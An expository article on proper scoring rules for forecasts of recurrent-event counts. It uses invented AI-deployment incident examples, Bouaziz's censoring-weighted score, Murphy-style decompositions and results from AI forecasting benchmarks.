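# Proper scoring rules for counts of repeated events, and their use in comparing AI forecasting systems

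## Repeated events, predicted counts and proper scores

Many events that people forecast can happen more than once to the same unit. A patient with heart disease may be hospitalized several times, a fault zone may produce several earthquakes in a year, and software may fail, be patched and fail again. Statisticians call these recurrent events. Forecasters usually predict a count, which is the number of events that will occur to a unit by the end of some period. A scoring rule is a formula that takes the forecast and the count later observed and returns a penalty.

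Suppose two forecasting systems, which may be statistical models, AI agents or groups of people, each predict how many incidents every AI deployment on a list will have next quarter. A deployment is one AI system in use in one setting. An incident is a recorded failure or harm involving that system, under a definition fixed beforehand. At the end of the quarter, each forecasting system turns out to have been closer on some of the deployments. Chance makes it hard to tell which system is better. A deployment that averages one incident a quarter will often have none and occasionally have three, so a poor forecast can land nearer the outcome than a good one. A usable score must still favour the better forecaster on average, and neither forecaster should be able to improve its average score by reporting a number that differs from its actual prediction.

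Deployed AI systems produce repeated incidents of the same kind. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 self-driving Waymo vehicles that had continued to pass stopped school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo had issued a software update to correct the fault, but most of the incidents came after the date when the company said every affected vehicle had the update. A forecaster who had assumed that the fix would work would have predicted too few incidents. One fault in shared software can also raise the counts in many places at once, so counts from different deployments are not independent.

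### Counts, rates and intensities

Write N(t) for the number of events that a unit has had by time t. This running total starts at zero and steps up by one at each event, and its mathematical name is a counting process. Nobody knows N(t) in advance, so a forecaster who must give a single number can at best aim for its mean, given what is known about the unit. Bouaziz (2023), in *Assessing model prediction performance for the expected cumulative number of recurrent events*, writes this target as

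μ*(t | X) = E[N*(t) | X(u), 0 ≤ u ≤ t].

Here N* is the complete count, including any events missed because of gaps in observation, and X is the covariates, the recorded facts about the unit. For a hospital patient these might include age and type of disease; for an AI deployment, the kind of task and the number of users. Bouaziz requires the covariates to be external, which roughly means that the events under study do not drive them. The quantity μ* is the true expected count, but it is "true" only relative to an information set, the facts that a forecast may use. Adding a useful covariate changes the true expected count of each deployment, even though the deployments themselves stay the same.

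The expected count accumulates over time at a rate, which recurrent-event statistics distinguishes from the intensity. *Smooth Penalized Marginal Intensity Models for Recurrent Event Data* (Coz, Charvat and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. The intensity at time t is the probability per unit of time that an event occurs at t, given the full history of the unit's earlier events. The rate is the same probability without regard to that history, and it equals the intensity averaged over all the histories the unit might have had. Both can also take covariates into account.

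An example shows the difference between the rate and the intensity. Suppose that half of all deployments have a steady 1 incident per quarter, half have a steady 3, and nothing on record distinguishes them. The rate for each deployment is 2 per quarter throughout. The intensity also starts at 2, but it changes with the deployment's incident history. If the first month passes without an incident, the deployment is more likely to belong to the half with 1 incident per quarter, and its intensity drops to about 1.7. If the month has two incidents instead, the intensity rises to about 2.6. Averaged over all possible outcomes for that month, the intensity is still 2.

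Different processes can therefore share one rate, so Coz and colleagues consider the rate unsuitable for describing the path of an individual unit. However, using the rate requires no assumption about how one event changes the chance of the next, which is hard to test and easy to get wrong. *The effect of omitted covariates in marginal and partially conditional recurrent event analyses* (Zhong and Cook, 2018) describes an important special case, the modulated Poisson process. In this process, earlier events carry no further information about the present risk once the covariates are known, so the intensity equals the rate given the covariates.

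For a forecast issued once, at the start of a quarter, the rate is the natural quantity to use. If nothing can end the process early, adding up the rate over the quarter gives the expected count exactly. The information set can include incidents from previous quarters, which are fixed facts about the deployment at the time of the forecast, but not incidents during the quarter. The intensity would matter for a system that revised its forecast every day. Bouaziz also builds on the rate, because the resulting score is valid for recurrent events in general, whether or not they follow a Poisson process.

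### Expected counts and whole distributions

A forecaster can report only the expected count or give a probability for every possible count. The second format, called a full-distribution forecast, contains more information. For example, two deployments might each have an expected count of one incident per quarter. In the first, counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a given rate, and the chance of a quarter with no incidents is 37 percent. In the second, nine quarters in ten have no incidents and one in ten has ten. An operator deciding how many people to keep on call would treat the two deployments very differently, but a forecast of "1" does not distinguish them.

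Forecasting a single number, the expected count, still has practical advantages. Any full-distribution forecast can be reduced to its mean, so forecasts in different formats can be compared. Expected counts can also be added. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, use this property for forecasts of the number of earthquakes in each cell of a map of Italy, where the expected count for the whole country is the sum over the cells. Full distributions are harder to combine, because the distribution of the total depends on whether earthquakes in different cells tend to occur together.

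### Scores that reward an honest forecast

The theory of scoring began with a complaint by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau about forecasters' incentives. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and so may predict something other than what he expects. Brier called this "hedging" and proposed a score that gave forecasters no reason to do it.

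The modern name for that property is propriety. Let S(P, y) be the penalty when the forecast is the distribution P and the outcome is y, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the rule as proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is Q. In words, a forecaster who believes Q expects no other report to do better than Q, and under a strictly proper rule expects every other report to do worse. Some authors turn the sign round and treat scores as rewards to maximise, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Nothing of substance depends on the choice. With penalties, lower is better.

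Consistency is the equivalent of propriety for single-number forecasts. A scoring function S(x, y) is consistent for the expected count if, whatever the distribution of the outcome, forecasting its mean gives the lowest possible average penalty. It is strictly consistent if only the mean does so. Squared error, (x − y)², is strictly consistent for the mean. Applied to the mean of a full-distribution forecast, it is also a proper scoring rule, but Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2021) note in *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* that it is not strictly proper. Two distributions with the same mean receive the same squared error, so it could not distinguish between the two deployments with an expected count of 1.

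The word "consistent" always needs a "for", because different error measures have different best answers. Squared error first. The average penalty for a forecast x is

E[(x − Y)²] = x² − 2x·E[Y] + E[Y²],

whose slope in x is 2x − 2E[Y]. The slope is zero at x = E[Y], so the best forecast is the mean. For absolute error, |x − Y|, consider raising x by a small step. The penalty grows by that step whenever the outcome lies at or below x, and shrinks by the same step whenever the outcome lies above. Raising x pays as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and stops paying at the median.

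For example, suppose a deployment has no incidents with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.2 and four with probability 0.2. Its expected count is 1 and its median is 0. The expected absolute error is 1.0 for a forecast of 0 and 1.2 for a forecast of 1. The expected squared error is 3.4 for a forecast of 0 and 2.4 for a forecast of 1. A forecaster who knows the exact distribution should therefore forecast 0 when scored by absolute error and 1 when scored by squared error.

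Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, ran a simulation in which this effect reversed a ranking. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew how the data arose and always gave the true mean, the "optimist" always said 5, and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The outcomes were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean, so a constant near zero did slightly better than the true mean. When the statistician knew beforehand that absolute error would be used, and gave the median instead, the statistician's absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that the organiser should either announce the scoring function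 in advance, or name the quantity wanted and use a score that is consistent for it.

The mismatch does harm when the data are incident counts. A Poisson count has a median of 0 whenever its mean is below about 0.69, so absolute error favours a quarterly forecast of zero for any deployment that averages one incident every two quarters. Across a hundred such deployments, the best forecasts under absolute error sum to zero, while the expected total is 50. The commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes the general point for retail sales that means add up across units but medians usually do not, and that low counts are seldom symmetric enough for the difference to vanish. In one survey that Gneiting cites, 44 percent of organisations used percentage error, which is even worse for counts because it divides by the outcome, which is often zero.

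### The yes-or-no case

If an event can happen at most once, the count is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability p that the event occurs. Squared error is then the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. Under absolute error, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

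Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score for a yes-or-no event. In his example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. The score is now also used outside meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses it, while Metaculus, another such platform, uses a logarithmic score.

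Scoring incident forecasts only on whether each deployment has at least one incident discards much of the information in a count. With Poisson counts, a deployment with an expected count of 1 has a 63 percent chance of at least one incident, and a deployment with an expected count of 3 has a 95 percent chance. The expected count triples, but the probability rises by only about half. A quarter with six incidents is also treated the same as a quarter with one.

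### Three forecasters and two kinds of deployment

To compare two forecasters, one subtracts the second's average penalty from the first's. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021), in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, judge by the sign of this difference, with a negative value favouring the first forecaster. Both must have forecast the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases mix the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the cases, as when one weather service works in a changeable climate and another in a settled one. A system that forecasts only quiet deployments may have a lower average penalty than a better system that forecasts busy ones.

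A simple invented case makes it possible to follow such a comparison in full. Half of a large set of deployments are quiet, with a true expected count of 1 incident per quarter. The other half are busy, with a true expected count of 3. Every forecaster can see which group a deployment belongs to, counts follow a Poisson distribution, and for the moment the deployments are independent of one another. Three forecasters give expected counts for the coming quarter:

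| Deployments | True expected count | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Busy half | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |

Forecaster A distinguishes the groups but slightly understates the difference between them. Forecaster B ignores the group and predicts the average over all deployments. Forecaster C gets the difference between the groups exactly right, but its prediction for each group is one incident too high.

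A single deployment's record shows none of this. A quiet deployment has no incidents in 37 percent of quarters and three or more in 8 percent, while a busy one has none in 5 percent and four or more in 35 percent. A randomly chosen quiet deployment will have more incidents than a randomly chosen busy one about 9 percent of the time, and the two will tie another 13 percent of the time. B and C also give the same number as each other for every quiet deployment, so any difference between their scores comes from the busy half.

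## How squared error divides into model error and irreducible noise

A forecaster who knew the true expected count of every deployment would still have some squared error. In the invented case above, forecasting 1 for each quiet deployment and 3 for each busy one gives an average squared error of 2, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean and the means average 2. No forecast based on the group alone can have a lower expected score. The expected scores of forecasters A, B and C all include this 2 and differ only in the model error added to it.

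### Why the two parts add up

Write N for a deployment's count over the quarter, m for the forecast and F for the information set, so that μ* = E[N | F]. Assume that someone observes every deployment for the whole quarter, since counts cut short need weighting first. The gap between the count and the forecast is

N − m = (N − μ*) + (μ* − m),

where N − μ* is the luck of the quarter and μ* − m is the forecaster's mistake. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

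E(N − m)² = E(N − μ*)² + E(μ* − m)² + 2E[(N − μ*)(μ* − m)].

The final piece, the cross term, is zero. To see why, hold the information fixed by looking only at quiet deployments. Forecaster A gives each of them 1.2 and the true expected count is 1, so the mistake is always −0.2. The luck varies from one deployment to the next but averages zero, because μ* is by definition the mean of N given the information. Multiplying it by a constant −0.2 leaves the average at zero. The same argument works for busy deployments and for any other state of the information, so it works overall. What remains is

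E(N − m)² = E(μ* − m)² + E Var(N | F).

The term E(μ* − m)² is the model error. The irreducible noise is E Var(N | F), the variance that remains in the count once the information F is known, averaged over deployments. Bouaziz proves a version for incompletely observed counts and calls the two terms "imprecision" and "inseparability". Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, proves the identity for any information set and for a family of penalties that includes squared error.

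The cross term averages out to zero over many deployments, but it can raise or lower the penalty in a single one. If a deployment has no incidents, A's penalty is 1.44, made up of 1 from luck, 0.04 from the mistake and 0.40 from the cross term, which is positive because the forecast was too high and the count came out low. If the deployment has three incidents, the penalty is 3.24, with 4 from luck, 0.04 from the mistake and −0.80 from the cross term.

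The derivation uses the mean of N given the information and requires a finite variance, but N does not have to be Poisson. The Poisson assumption was used only to calculate the noise as 2. The deployment described earlier, with ten incidents in one quarter out of ten and none in the others, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. A forecast of 1.2 therefore has a model error of 0.04 and an expected score of 9.04. For a Poisson count with the same mean, the model error would also be 0.04, but the expected score would be 1.04.

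Deployments need not be independent of one another either, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts are dependent. Suppose all the quiet deployments run the same model and always have identical counts. Each count still has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so A's expected score stays the same. But the average score in any one quarter can now differ much more from its expected value, because the quiet half of the deployments contributes only one independent draw.

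This division assumes that the forecast uses only information in F. A forecaster who had already seen the counts could report m = N and score 0, far below the noise, because the cross term would be −4 and exactly cancel the other two terms. A language model may have seen the counts if the events happened before its training data ended. For that reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scores older and newer questions separately.

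### Yes-or-no events

When an event can happen at most once, μ* is the probability q and the variance of the outcome is q(1 − q). For a reported probability p, the expected Brier score is then (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, derive this directly. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise the penalty is p², so the average is

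q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

In the earlier example, where the probability was 0.7, the noise is 0.21. Reporting 0.5 adds a model error of 0.04 and reporting 1 adds 0.09, which gives the expected penalties of 0.25 and 0.30 found before.

For a yes-or-no event, the probability q determines the noise, which is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when q is 0 or 1. With counts, two deployments can have the same expected count but different noise, such as variances of 1 and 9.

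### Miscalibration and lost information

Model error can arise in two ways that call for different remedies. Let E[N | m] be the average count among all deployments that receive the forecast m. A forecaster is calibrated if this average always equals m. The model error then splits again:

E(μ* − m)² = E(m − E[N | m])² + E(E[N | m] − μ*)².

Among deployments with the same forecast, m − E[N | m] is constant and μ* has mean E[N | m], so the cross term is again zero.

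The quantity E(m − E[N | m])² is the miscalibration, the mean squared gap between a forecast and the expected count among deployments given that forecast. The other part, E(E[N | m] − μ*)², is lost information. It equals the average variance of μ* among deployments with the same forecast, so it is positive when their true expected counts differ. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same three-way split into miscalibration, lost information and noise for every proper scoring rule on outcomes with finitely many categories. Machine-learning papers often call lost information "grouping loss", as *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) does for the Brier score. *Beyond calibration* (2022), which studies neural networks, calls the sum of miscalibration and grouping loss "epistemic loss".

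The three forecasters can now be scored in full:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost information | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Irreducible noise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected score | 2.04 | 3 | 3 |

B and C tie, although B is perfectly calibrated and C is miscalibrated. B's forecasts match the deployments' average of 2, but unlike C's, they don't distinguish quiet deployments from busy ones. C would therefore be better for an operator choosing which deployments to inspect, and B would be better for one budgeting for the total number of incidents.

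C's fault is also much easier to repair. Someone with enough past data could learn that C's forecasts run one too high and subtract 1 from each, reducing the expected score to 2. The same procedure would correct A's forecasts to 1 and 3, also giving an expected score of 2. It can't help B, because B's forecast is the same for every deployment and would still be the same for every deployment after any correction. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that recalibrating a forecast can remove miscalibration, but recovering lost information takes a different forecast that retains more of what is known about each case.

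Calibration checks therefore cannot detect B's error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a yes-or-no example in which half of the cases have a probability of 0.9, the other half have 0.1, and the forecaster always says 0.5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but 0.16 of its expected Brier score of 0.25 comes from lost information and 0.09 from noise. An even weaker check compares the average forecast with the average outcome. A's forecasts average 2, as the counts do, so this check would flag only C.

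### Murphy's uncertainty, reliability and resolution

Forecasters have long used a different three-way split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 for the Brier score. It groups together all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same probability. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out the terms. Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of the event in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between the groups' frequencies and the overall frequency ō. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), the variance of the outcomes over the whole set. For counts, the corresponding formula is

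expected score = Var(N) − Var(E[N | m]) + E(m − E[N | m])²,

or uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Murphy's reliability is the same quantity as miscalibration, so a perfectly reliable forecaster has a "reliability" of zero. Brehmer and colleagues apply this kind of split to expected earthquake counts, under the names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, again without assuming Poisson counts.

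Siegert shows that we can also calculate each term from the scores of three forecasts: the original, a recalibrated version, and a constant forecast equal to the overall average. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. Resolution is the improvement from the constant forecast to the recalibrated one, and reliability is the improvement from the original to the recalibrated one. In the running example, B is the constant forecaster, so uncertainty is B's score of 3. C's recalibrated version scores 2, so C has a resolution of 1 and a reliability of 1, and its score is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3.

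The two splits differ in their starting point. The outcome variance of 3 consists of the noise of 2 and a variance of 1 in the true expected counts. In general,

Var(N) = E Var(N | F) + Var(μ*).

This is the law of total variance, from which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) also derives Murphy's terms. The variance of the true expected counts, Var(μ*), is the highest resolution that any forecaster with the given information can achieve. Any shortfall is lost information. Forecasters A and C achieve the full resolution, while B achieves none.

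Murphy's uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them and drops out of comparisons. In recent AI papers, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call it the "irreducible uncertainty" of the outcomes, and Li and colleagues call it "irreducible base-rate variance", but good forecasters score below it. In the results of Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193 on prediction-market questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, while the uncertainty of those questions was 0.215. Resolution lowered Opus's score by 0.034 from that level, and miscalibration raised it by 0.012.

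The uncertainty term also depends on using a constant forecast as the benchmark. Siegert used a penalty that scores whole distributions to evaluate forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. Replacing the fixed long-term distribution with a forecast based on the previous summer reduced the uncertainty term from 0.215 to 0.179 degrees.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) uses "irreducible" for a smaller quantity, the variation in outcomes among cases with the same forecast, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. This quantity includes error from information the forecast lost as well as noise, so it is the lowest expected error only for forecasters who rework the same forecast. It is 3 for B, but A scores 2.04 with access to the same facts.

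### Noise depends on the information set

Whether noise is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a regulator counts incidents in the quarter they enter the official register. On average, half of the incidents that will be registered next quarter for each deployment have already happened and are waiting in a queue. The number waiting and the number still to come are independent Poisson counts, so the total is Poisson as before. The noise is still 2 for a forecaster who knows only the deployment's group, but it is 1 for a forecaster who also sees the queue, because only the incidents still to come are uncertain.

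Adding the queue to the information set does not change the scores of A, B and C, because their forecasts and the outcomes stay the same. It moves one unit from noise to lost information, so A's model error is now 1.04, and B's and C's are both 2. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado extend the chain by one step, to a "true probability" given the complete state of the world. Part of what looks irreducible to someone with the recorded facts is then variation in the true probability that those facts do not capture.

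This matters when forecasters have different information. Suppose Forecaster D sees the queue but not the group, and makes the best possible use of it. D's expected score is about 1.20, below the noise of 2 that limits A. A's expected score is 0.84 higher than D's, but measuring each forecaster against its own information would make them look almost equally good, because A would have a model error of 0.04 and D would have none.

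The remedy is to define the true expected count conditional on the forecasters' combined information F, which here is the group and the queue together. Both forecasts are then functions of F, as the derivation requires, and both forecasters face the same noise of 1. A's model error is 1.04 and D's is about 0.20, which accounts for the difference of 0.84. Adding more facts to F would lower the noise and raise both model errors by the same amount, so the difference would not change. We can therefore compare scores without deciding which information set is the right one. However, A's larger model error no longer implies worse reasoning, since A may have had less information.

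The resolution term does reflect better information. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one forecaster "sufficient" for another if someone could use the first's forecasts, plus random numbers, to imitate the second's with the same statistical relation to the outcomes. Bröcker proves that the sufficient forecaster always has at least as much resolution. C is sufficient for B, because replacing all of C's forecasts with 2 gives B's forecasts. The two tie only because C is miscalibrated.

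### Why the noise is hard to measure

In the running example, the noise is known because the example specifies how the counts arise. With real deployments, it is usually unknown. Suppose a hundred deployments each have a different record, with their own model version, operator and users, and each supplies one count for the quarter. The same hundred counts could arise if some undiscovered rule determined them exactly from the records, making the noise 0, or if the records were useless for predicting them, making the noise the entire outcome variance. For example, a count of 3 from the only deployment with a particular record could reflect an expected count of 3, or an expected count of 1 and chance variation.

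Separating these possibilities requires replicates, which are several counts produced under the same information. In the running example, many deployments share each group label, so the variance within each group estimates the noise. Repeated quarters from one deployment could also serve as replicates if its risk stayed constant, but a software update or a change of users can alter that risk.

The alternative is to make assumptions. If counts are Poisson given the information, the noise equals the average count, which is easy to estimate. But for the deployment with ten incidents in one quarter out of ten, this method estimates the noise as 1 when it is actually 9. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest substituting a powerful reference model for the unknown true probabilities. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the reference model, and any pattern that the model misses can be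 counted as noise.

The noise cannot exceed the expected score of any forecaster who uses only the given information. Since A's score is 2.04, at least 0.96 of B's score of 3 is model error. We can conclude this without knowing how the counts arise.

The noise can also make up most of a score. Bouaziz simulated recurrent events whose rate depended on two covariates and predicted them with a model that ignored both. The simulation's true expected counts were known, so Bouaziz could calculate each term, and at one late time point the noise was about 84 percent of the score. Wüthrich found a similar effect with 100,000 simulated insurance policies and a penalty suited to claim sizes. Correcting a premium rule with a serious calibration fault reduced its average penalty only from 0.31901 to 0.31778, about 0.4 percent. A high share of noise doesn't mean a forecast is bad, since the share is 98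 percent for A and 67 percent for B.

Percentage improvements are misleading for the same reason. A's score is 32 percent lower than B's, but A's model error is 96 percent lower. Bouaziz warns against such relative scores because the noise in the denominator is unknown, and recommends subtracting one score from the other instead.

### Why score differences avoid the problem

For a single deployment with forecasts a and b, the difference between the two penalties is

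(a − N)² − (b − N)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2N).

The N² terms cancel, so the expected difference depends on the mean counts but not on their variance. For a quiet deployment with N incidents, A's penalty minus B's is 1.6N − 2.56, which averages −0.96 when the expected count is 1. For a busy deployment, the difference is 3.84 − 1.6N, which also averages −0.96 when the expected count is 3. This is the gap between A's expected penalty of 2.04 and B's of 3, and a scorer can estimate it by averaging the observed differences, without knowing μ* or the noise.

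The size of the score differences matters as well as their sign. On busy deployments, the only ones where B and C differ, B is closer 42 percent of the time, C is closer 35 percent of the time, and they tie on the rest. Counting wins would favour B, but their expected scores are equal because C wins when there are many incidents, and its wins tend to be larger.

Luck still affects how precisely one can estimate a difference. With 100 independent deployments drawn at random, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and its expected value) is about 0.38 for A's average score and 0.50 for B's. It falls to 0.23 for the difference between their scores on the same deployments, because much of the luck is common to both. Li and colleagues also found that comparing real forecasts on the same questions gave a more precise result. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and the newer Opus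 4.6 scored 0.192 on recent questions, with widely overlapping 95 percent intervals. But on the 1,501 questions that both had answered, the interval for the difference excluded zero, running from 0.001 to 0.017 in favour of the older model.

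## Incomplete follow-up and the score for recurrent events

The identity for squared error assumed that we observe every deployment for the whole forecast period. In practice the record often stops early, because an operator leaves a reporting scheme, a patient moves away or the analyst has to stop collecting data. Statisticians call this censoring. The count then misses later events, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the full count appears to predict too many.

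Suppose every deployment has incidents at a steady rate of 1 per quarter, so the true expected count over two quarters is 2. Observation of each deployment ends at a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 3 quarters. Only a third of the deployments are observed for the full two quarters, and the average number of incidents recorded per deployment in that period is 1.33. Against these raw counts, a forecast of 1.33 would score better than the correct forecast of 2.

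### Weighting the observed events

Bouaziz's proposed score compensates for missing events by counting some observed events as more than one. Let G(u) be the probability that a unit with given covariates is still under observation at time u. In the example, G(u) = 1 − u/3. An incident half a quarter after the start had a 0.83 chance of being recorded, so it counts as 1/0.83 = 1.2 incidents. An incident at 1.5 quarters had a 0.5 chance, so it counts as 2.

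To score a forecast m for the period up to time t, the scorer adds up these weights for each unit, subtracts the forecast, squares the result and averages over the n units:

score = (1/n) Σ (Wᵢ − mᵢ)², where Wᵢ = the sum of 1/G(u) over the observed events of unit i up to t.

For example, a deployment with incidents at 0.5 and 1.5 quarters has a weighted count W of 3.2, and a forecast of 2 receives a penalty of 1.44. The weighted count is the same whether observation stopped at 1.8 quarters or continued to the end, even though in the second case the scorer knows the count was exactly 2. A deployment that drops out on the first day has a weighted count of 0 whatever happens to it later. W is therefore an unreliable estimate of any single deployment's count, but it is correct on average. An event at time u enters the record with probability G(u) and then counts as 1/G(u), so it contributes 1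 on average. Summing over all events gives E[W | X] = μ*, the true expected count.

### The two propositions and their assumptions

Bouaziz's first proposition describes the expected score when the scorer knows G exactly:

E(W − m)² = E(μ* − m)² + A(t).

The first term is the model error. The second, A(t), is the same for every forecast and is never negative. The proof for the uncensored case still holds with W in place of the count, because W also has mean μ* given the covariates. It gives A(t) = E[W²] − E[μ*²], the variance of the weighted count given the covariates, averaged over units.

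In practice the scorer has to estimate G, and the forecast usually comes from a model fitted to a limited sample. The second proposition shows that the calculated score still approaches the theoretical one as the number of units grows, uniformly over all times up to the end of the study. The fitted model need not be correct, but it must converge to some function of time and covariates. The score then measures how far that function is from μ*. To prove this, Bouaziz shows that the difference made by replacing the true G with its estimate shrinks to zero, and then applies the law of large numbers to the remaining averages.

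These results rest on several assumptions:

- The units are independent and identically distributed. Deployments that share a model or an update violate this.
- Censoring is independent of the events given the covariates, so the units still under observation at any time have the same event rate as all units with the same covariates.
- The estimate of G converges to the true G, including any dependence on the covariates.
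- Every kind of unit has a positive chance of remaining under observation up to t. In the example, an incident at 2.9 quarters would count as 30, and at 3 quarters the weight would be infinite.

Bouaziz also requires an upper limit on the number of events per unit. A Poisson count has no upper limit, but the first proposition requires only a finite variance.

### Censoring adds to the noise

The term A(t) does not depend on the forecast, but it does depend on how the data were collected. With complete follow-up, the noise in the example would be the Poisson variance, 2. With censoring it is

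A(2) = 8 − 3 ln 3 ≈ 4.70.

The increase has two causes. Late incidents have large weights, so each one that happens to be observed raises W by more than 1. Among deployments with the same length of follow-up, this produces an average variance of 3 ln 3, or about 3.30. The length of follow-up also varies, and deployments that are observed for longer have higher weighted counts on average, which adds the other 1.41.

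Longer observation would remove this extra noise, which does not come from the incidents themselves. It is "irreducible" only in the sense that no forecaster can reduce it. Raw scores from two datasets with different follow-up are therefore not comparable, even if the same forecaster predicted the same kind of event equally well in both.

The expected difference between two forecasters' scores does not change, because A(t) cancels. A forecast of 2 still beats a forecast of 3 by 1 on average. But the variance of the observed difference grows in proportion to A(t), so the scorer needs about 2.35 times as many deployments to estimate the difference with the same precision. Discarding every deployment without complete follow-up would require three times as many.

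### The link to the Brier score

If each unit can have at most one event, Bouaziz's third proposition shows that the new score equals the Brier score plus a term that does not depend on the forecast, so the expected difference between any two forecasters is the same on both scores. The extra term arises because the weighted outcome is 0 or 1/G(u) instead of 0 or 1. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.5, at a time spread evenly over the two quarters. Under the censoring in the example, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and an expected value of about 0.57 on the new score.

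The version of the Brier score commonly used for censored data avoids the extra term by weighting the squared errors rather than changing the outcomes. A unit with an observed event gets the weight 1/G evaluated at the time of the event, and a unit still free of events at t gets the weight 1/G(t). This method has to distinguish units known to be free of events from units that dropped out. That distinction works for a single event but has no simple equivalent for counts.

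### Simulations and the gain over a reference model

In the simulation where noise made up about 84 percent of the score at t = 2.5, Bouaziz fitted a model without covariates to 200 units and scored it on 1,000 others. Events followed a Poisson process whose rate rose over time, so most happened late. Observation of each unit ended at a random time between 0 and 3, so few units were still under observation by then, and the weights reached 6.

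Censoring accounts for nearly all of that noise. Bouaziz's supporting information gives a formula for A(t), which with these settings comes to about 398 at t = 2.5, compared with a model error of about 68. If observation had been complete, the noise would have been the average Poisson variance, about 16, or only about a fifth of the score. The 84 percent therefore results from this pattern of follow-up and is a poor measure of how predictable the events were.

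The score difference that Bouaziz recommends is the gain over a reference model, usually one without covariates:

gain = score of the reference − score of the model.

A larger gain is better. In a second set of simulations, the best attainable gains were 1.7, 27.7 and 122.4 at times 1, 2 and 2.9. Bouaziz fitted a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline rate by a factor for each covariate, to 50 units. Its average gains were 1.95, 26.33 and 127.52 with both covariates, and 0.96, 10.06 and 46.93 with only one. The gain therefore ranked the two models correctly at every time. Two of the averages exceed the best attainable gain. This can happen because Bouaziz used a single test sample throughout, and averaging over 500 repeated fits does not remove the sampling error in that test sample.

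Taking a difference does not correct faulty weights. G is usually estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method, which ignores covariates and produces one curve for the share of units still under observation. The scikit-survival library uses this method to compute the weights in its *sksurv.metrics.brier_score* function. When Bouaziz made censoring depend on the covariates, Kaplan–Meier weights produced a score that was clearly too high. Weights from a correctly specified Cox model and from a random survival forest, a flexible method based on decision trees, both gave scores close to the right value.

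Faulty weights can also reverse the ranking of the two forecasters from the earlier example. Suppose all quiet deployments stay under observation for the quarter, but half of the busy ones leave the scheme on the first day for reasons unrelated to incidents. A scorer who ignores the groups estimates G as 0.75 for every deployment. The weighted counts then average 1.33 for quiet deployments and 2 for busy ones, instead of 1 and 3. Forecaster B, who predicts 2 for every deployment, has an expected score about 0.11 lower than Forecaster A, who predicts 1.2 for quiet deployments and 2.8 for busy ones. With correct weights, A's expected score is 0.96 lower than B's.

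### Hospital admissions for atrial fibrillation

Bouaziz applied the score to 174 patients in Copenhagen with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They had 325 hospital admissions for the condition over an average follow-up of 1,279 days. The 124 patients with the persistent type had 305 of these admissions, and the 50 with the paroxysmal type, in which episodes come and go, had 20. Death or permanent atrial fibrillation ended the process for 45 patients, and the other 129 were censored.

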